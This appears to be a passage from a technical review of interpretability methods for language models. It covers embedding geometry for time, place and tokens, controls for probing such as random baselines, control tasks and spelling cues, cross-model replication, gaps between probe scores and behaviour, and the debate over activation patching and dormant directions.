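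Modell applied this method to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. At layer 16, Modell found a bent curve for time and a surface for location. Modell then rotated the functions to make them easier to read. The rotated time functions roughly separated the decades, and many of the location functions each picked out a single state. Adding points from the time curve to a title's vector could move the model's answer towards a chosen release year.

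The penalty forces the curve to be smooth, so its smoothness is not a finding. The method also assumes that $z$ is independent of everything else in the vector, which is doubtful for songs because the mix of genres changes over time. If hip-hop titles are mostly recent, part of the "time" curve may represent genre.

Individual titles are also hard to place. Linear predictions of the five rotated time functions had $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.44 on works held out from training, so they explain less than half of the variation. Path lengths should be more reliable between the average vectors for two decades than between two songs. Modell adds that large models may need tens of thousands of examples, or a reduction to fewer dimensions first.

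### Input embeddings are not one smooth surface

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) found evidence against smooth shapes in a different set of vectors. They tested all the input embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. On a smooth surface with $n$ dimensions, the number of tokens within a small distance $r$ of any token grows like $r^n$, which is a straight line with slope $n$ on logarithmic axes. A sudden change in slope suggests a sharp bend, a pinch or a change in dimension.

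They found significant changes at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma, 40 in Mistral and 54 in Pythia. They also tested a looser kind of shape, whose slope can fall as $r$ grows but can't rise. A ribbon is one example, since it looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from further away. They rejected the looser shape at a few tokens in GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral, and at none in Pythia.

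A single genuine failure of the test rules out a smooth surface for the whole vocabulary. However, the significance threshold of 0.001 would flag about 50 tokens by chance in GPT-2 or Pythia and 32 in each of the other models, which is close to the reported numbers. Robinson and colleagues say their p-values account for multiple testing, but if the counts are uncorrected, many of the flagged tokens could be false alarms. The smallest p-values, all below one in a million, are hard to attribute to chance. The test also depends on the range of distances, which the researchers chose by inspecting plots, and a smooth but sharply curved surface could fail it.

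Robinson and colleagues warn that path lengths between tokens may be unstable and unrelated to meaning, which is a good reason not to build one neighbour graph from a whole vocabulary. Their warning doesn't contradict the results for months or years, because those concern a single feature in later layers or in text embeddings, usually after projection onto a few directions. Even input embeddings can contain an orderly sequence, such as ALBERT's year tokens, described in an earlier section.

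### Choosing a summary from the data

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare candidate shapes directly. Each shape supplies a target distance $d_{ij}$ for every pair of labels. For a line it is the difference between the labels, for a circle the straight-line distance across it, and for clusters 0 within a group and 1 between groups. They fit a linear map $W$ to these targets, much as Hewitt and Manning did for trees, and compute the error on held-out vectors:

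$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \big(\|W(x_i - x_j)\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

The best-fitting shape depended on the prompt. When a text gave dates for three people, the vectors at the last token best fitted a circle if the question was who came first, and clusters if it was who was born in spring. Scores for different shapes were often close, so Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to separate them.

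A simpler first check is to plot similarity against the gap between labels. This requires choosing the labels and the distances between them in advance, and centring the vectors.

| As the gap between labels grows | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| Cosine drops once, at the group boundary, and then stays level | Cluster label |
| Cosine falls over the whole range | Cosine, or the angle if the points lie on a circle |
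| Cosine falls at first, then levels off or rises, while path length keeps growing | Path length |

Path length should also change little when $K$ goes up by one or two. A sudden drop for distant pairs points to a short circuit.

The plot can't show whether the model uses the space between labels. To test this with months, a researcher could compare the vectors for "January" in "3 January" and "30 January", with the day placed first so that a decoder-only model can take it into account. If the vector from "30 January" is clearly closer to February, and control phrases don't cause the same shift, positions along the curve may carry information about the date. If both vectors stay at the same point, the months are better described as twelve clusters with a circular order.

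## Checking that a grouping is real and that the model uses it

A cluster of bird names or a circle of months among the token vectors can look convincing and still be a false result. It may come from chance, a learned map that memorised its labels, similar spelling, or an accident of one model's training. A grouping that passes checks for all of these is a real property of the vectors, but the model may not use it.

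### Chance

Suppose a token's nearest neighbour in a 64-dimensional subspace has a cosine of 0.45 with it. That sounds high, but unrelated vectors would do just as well. Random cosines in $d$ dimensions have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a nearest-neighbour search picks the highest of thousands of them:

| Dimensions | Standard deviation | Typical best match among 32,000 random vectors |
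|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.065 |
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

These figures assume that the vectors vary equally in every direction, which real token vectors don't. If the centred vectors have variances $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_d$ along their principal components, the standard deviation is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

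This equals $1/\sqrt{d}$ when all the variances are the same. But if one direction holds half the total variance, the result is at least 0.5, however many coordinates there are. It is therefore safer to measure the chance level on random pairs of tokens from the same layer and the same kind of text.

A learned subspace also has to score higher than random subspaces of the same rank, because random maps separated BERT's word senses almost as well as trained ones. One can test this by scoring 999 random subspaces on the same held-out pairs and seeing where the learned one ranks. Angles between concepts need a random baseline too, since whitening makes even random groups of words nearly orthogonal.

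### Memorised labels

Random subspaces are too easy a comparison for a map that has seen labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on labels that mean nothing. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be a verb throughout. A probe can predict such labels in new sentences only by recognising each word and recalling its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, the results were:

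| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real task. But the 1,000-unit probe learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

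Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Their bilinear probe is the closest to a learned similarity measure. It scores pairs of words with $x^\top A\, y$ to find which word each word depends on. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe reached 89.0% on real links and 82.4% on random ones, a selectivity of only 6.6, so even a simple probe can memorise a lot. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but that figure is for a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off inputs.)

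*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the ideal model for the task only has to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe. The paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Token vectors contain the word's identity, so success on random labels depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

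*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, and memorising the labels increases that number.

For word groups, holding out whole words is simpler than measuring selectivity. A map trained on random labels should score at chance on the held-out words, because random labels can't carry over to new words. Shuffled labels are still useful when a researcher reports the best of many layers. Repeating the whole search a few hundred times with shuffled labels shows how high the best score can get by chance.

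*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the verbs in its test sentences also appeared in training. The researchers used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary leaves, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John does. They trained linear probes on vectors from seven models to identify who leaves. When they held out one sentence at a time, the probes for three of the smaller models got at least 90% of the "promised" type right. When they held out every sentence with the same main verb, accuracy fell by at least 30 points in all six smaller models. For Qwen3-14B, the largest model, it fell only from 95.8% to 94.4%.

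Even the 14B result is weaker evidence than it seems. The right answer is the same for every sentence of a given type, so the probe only has to sort the main verbs into two classes. Success on new verbs suggests that the model represents this difference between verbs, but not necessarily that it represents John as the person who leaves.

### Spelling and other surface cues

A grouping based on spelling can pass all of these checks. A map trained on "blackbird" and "bluebird" might generalise perfectly to "seabird" by detecting "bird" at the end of the word. Testing it on an unrelated pair with similar spelling, such as "blackbird" and "blackboard", exposes this shortcut.

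To check whether the matching worked, one can score the same pairs without a model by counting the three-letter sequences they share. If this baseline alone gives an AUC of 0.85, a cosine measure with an AUC of 0.88 adds very little.

Shuffling labels can also control for a specific cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would work when patched. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and success. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For birds and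 furniture, the equivalent is to shuffle categories only among words with the same number of tokens, capitalisation and ending.

Another control is a model with random weights, which has the same tokeniser, text and positions as the trained model but has learned nothing. Even so, Hewitt and Manning recovered 60% of grammatical links from an untrained layer.

Testing a model with random weights reveals similarities that come from the tokeniser or the prompt. Suppose "blackbird" and "blackboard" each consist of "black" and one other token, and all the input embeddings are random. If each word's vector is the average of its two token embeddings, the two vectors have a cosine of about 0.5 before any training because both include the embedding for "black".

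But comparing a trained model with a random one can't rule out spelling similarities that the model learned. "Cat" and "cat" have unrelated vectors in an untrained model and similar ones in many trained models. The comparison could therefore make a grouping by spelling look like a grouping by meaning, so this control doesn't replace matched pairs.

### Other models

Replication catches groupings that depend on one model's rogue dimensions, random starting values or arbitrary scaling. The strongest replication uses a different architecture. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared transformers with state-space models, which have no attention and compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state. Both kinds have a residual stream, and the researchers chose models with the same tokeniser, so they could directly compare vectors for the same tokens.

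To compare two models, researchers took 10,000 tokens from educational web text, found each token's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in each model, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. The overlap between fully trained transformers and state-space models was high at matching depths. Pythia, the transformer whose training they could follow, already resembled the state-space model Mamba after about 4% of Pythia's training.

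Tokens had similar neighbours across the models, even though the models' vectors were distributed very differently. In the transformers, one direction accounted for a large share of the variance, while in the state-space models the variance was spread much more evenly. In Jamba2, which mixes attention and state-space layers, that direction's share rose after each attention layer and fell again over the layers that followed. This also supports the idea that attention contributes to anisotropy.

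The meaning of the agreement on neighbours is less clear. Two unrelated lists of ten out of 10,000 tokens would share only 0.1% of their entries on average, but two models can easily exceed that without representing meaning in similar ways. Suppose a rare token occurs 11 times in the sample, and both models place all its uses close together. Each use then has the other ten as its neighbours in both models, and the overlap is 100% even if the models represent nothing in common except the token's identity. Excluding other uses of the same token would test shared meaning better.

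Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also compared the arrangement of whole sets of vectors using centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1. Without whitening, the similarity averaged 0.78 for facts of one type, such as people's occupations, and 0.52 for general text. Repeated tokens could also contribute to the figure for facts, because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took each vector at the last token of the fact's object, and many people share an occupation.

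Agreement between models can't rule out a shared cause. Models with the same tokeniser split "blackbird" the same way, and a badly chosen prompt affects all of them.

### Probe scores and behaviour

A real grouping may still have no effect on the model's answers. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with better syntax probe scores also have better grammar. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 open models: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal version, and one that identifies the word each word depends on. They first subtracted each word's input embedding to reduce the influence of the word's meaning.

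They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. The structural probe did best, but explained only about 5% of the variation between models after adjustment for sample size.

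A model might do well on both measures just because its vectors are better in general. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe that has nothing to do with syntax. It predicts the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech. Two of the syntax probes predicted accuracy in only one area of grammar, agreement between words like "herself" and the words they refer to. But the control probe also predicted accuracy on one of the grammar tests, which covered irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation like the one for agreement is poor evidence that the models rely on the syntax a probe finds.

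They also looked at individual sentences in four difficult tests. If a model uses the link between subject and verb, it should get agreement right more often when the probe finds that link. In three of the four tests, the model and the probe were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, which is about what you would expect if the two were unrelated. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time and the probe 60%, they match 56% of the time by chance.

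This shows that a probe score can't replace a test of behaviour, but the models may still use the syntax in their vectors. All 32 could use it and differ in accuracy for other reasons, or they could use syntax in a form that these probes don't detect. With only 32 models, a moderate correlation would also be easy to overlook.

Lu and colleagues claim to have found information that models encode but don't use. For the "promised" sentences, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B Instruct was right 90.3% of the time, but the model answered 25.0% of the questions correctly, apparently because it tended to pick the nearest noun. In a test with paraphrases, the probe on Qwen3-14B Instruct was right 100% of the time, and the model answered 58.3% of the questions correctly.

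The researchers' own controls weaken both examples. In the small model, the probe relied on recognising particular verbs. In the large model, much of the gap depends on how they posed the question. When they averaged over both orders of the answer options, the model's accuracy on these sentences was 93.8% in one format and 95.8% in another. A third scoring method, without this averaging, gave 50.0%. The probe score is also the highest across all layers and five combinations of token positions. A gap between encoding and use is plausible, but 48 sentences are too few to show how large it is.

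### Swapping tokens within a subspace

Changing the vector during a run tests use more directly. If robin and wren are similar in a subspace that the model uses for categories, they should be interchangeable there. If $UU^\top$ is the projection onto the subspace, patching the value from $y$ into $x$ gives

$$x' = x + UU^\top(y - x)$$

In the four-word example, robin is $(10, 1, 1)$ and chair is $(10, -1, 1)$. Patching coordinate 2 from chair into robin gives the vector for chair, while patching it from sparrows changes nothing.

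With a prompt like "A robin is a kind of", a category subspace should pass three tests:

- Patching from "wren" should leave the answer at "bird".
- Patching from "chair" should change it to "furniture".
- Patching everything outside the subspace from "chair" should leave it at "bird".

Any subspace that the model ignores would pass the "wren" test, so passing it is weak evidence without the other tests. The token vectors have to be close in distance, not just in angle. Two vectors at $(1, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$ in the subspace have a cosine of 1, but swapping them could still change the output.

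Random subspaces are again the usual control, but they can be too weak. A random 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average 1/64 of the squared difference between two vectors, so patching it barely changes the token vector. A learned subspace that contains half of that squared difference would probably have more effect whatever it represents. A fairer control moves the vector in a random direction, as far as the learned patch does.

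Lu and colleagues found that a probe's direction can fail a test like this. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, adding or subtracting the direction changed none of the answers they tracked, even at large strengths. But replacing the full vectors of both names and the final verb did help. At layer 26, vectors from a sentence the model had answered correctly corrected wrong answers 37 percentage points more often than vectors from a sentence it had got wrong. The probe had worked best at layer 16. The model therefore seems to use something in those vectors other than the direction the probe found.

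### Dormant directions

Patching can also produce a false positive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a tiny network. The network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always $x$. The first value is disconnected, meaning that the output ignores it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

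Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the third value unchanged. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The patch changed the dormant value only because the disconnected value differed between the two inputs, and the dormant value then changed the output.

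Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task with two names. They trained one direction inside a feed-forward block and one in the residual stream to switch the model's answer from the correct name to the repeated one. Below, 100% means that the patch removes the model's average preference for the correct name:

| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers switched |
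|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden values of the block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the feed-forward block works mainly through its disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself, and replacing the whole block does nothing useful. The researchers could find an even more effective direction after giving the block random weights. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part, which here is the part that the three most relevant attention heads can't read.

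Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test would label even the third hidden value an illusion, though it clearly carries the number. They calculate that removing the disconnected part of that direction reduces the output after patching from 5 to 1.8.

That calculation leaves the remaining part shorter than length 1, which weakens the patch. Scaling it to length 1 gives $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along that direction gives hidden values of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5. So the third value passes the test after all. But the misleading direction passes too, because removing its disconnected part and scaling the rest leaves the same vector. With a single output number, only one direction matters, and patching along it always replaces the output completely. The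 tiny network is a good example of the problem, but we can't use it to check whether the test detects the problem. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block writes to 768 coordinates.

Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. They count a patch that switches 4.2% of answers as a null result, since the model gets 91.6% of the task right. Measuring the lost preference can also exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of concern that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a part that moves the odds halfway can matter.

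Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The training may have found a direction that only produces that one answer. This objection doesn't apply to the task with two names, because its test sentences used new names, objects and places.

The two groups agree about the residual stream. Wu and colleagues' own direction in the residual stream after the same layer switched about 70% of answers, compared with 4% in the feed-forward block. This is reassuring for research on token vectors, because no earlier layer can bypass a patch to the residual stream at the same position. But an attention head reads only a small part of the vector, and a trained direction could combine a part that the head doesn't read with a part that is normally dormant.

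A researcher with a subspace for birds and furniture can check whether the model normally uses it by patching the whole token vector as well. If replacing the whole vector for "robin" with the one for "chair" hardly changes the answer, but replacing only the part in the subspace does, the subspace patch is probably activating something that stays inactive on ordinary text. The test should use words that were not used to train the subspace, so that a successful swap can't come from answers learned in that training.
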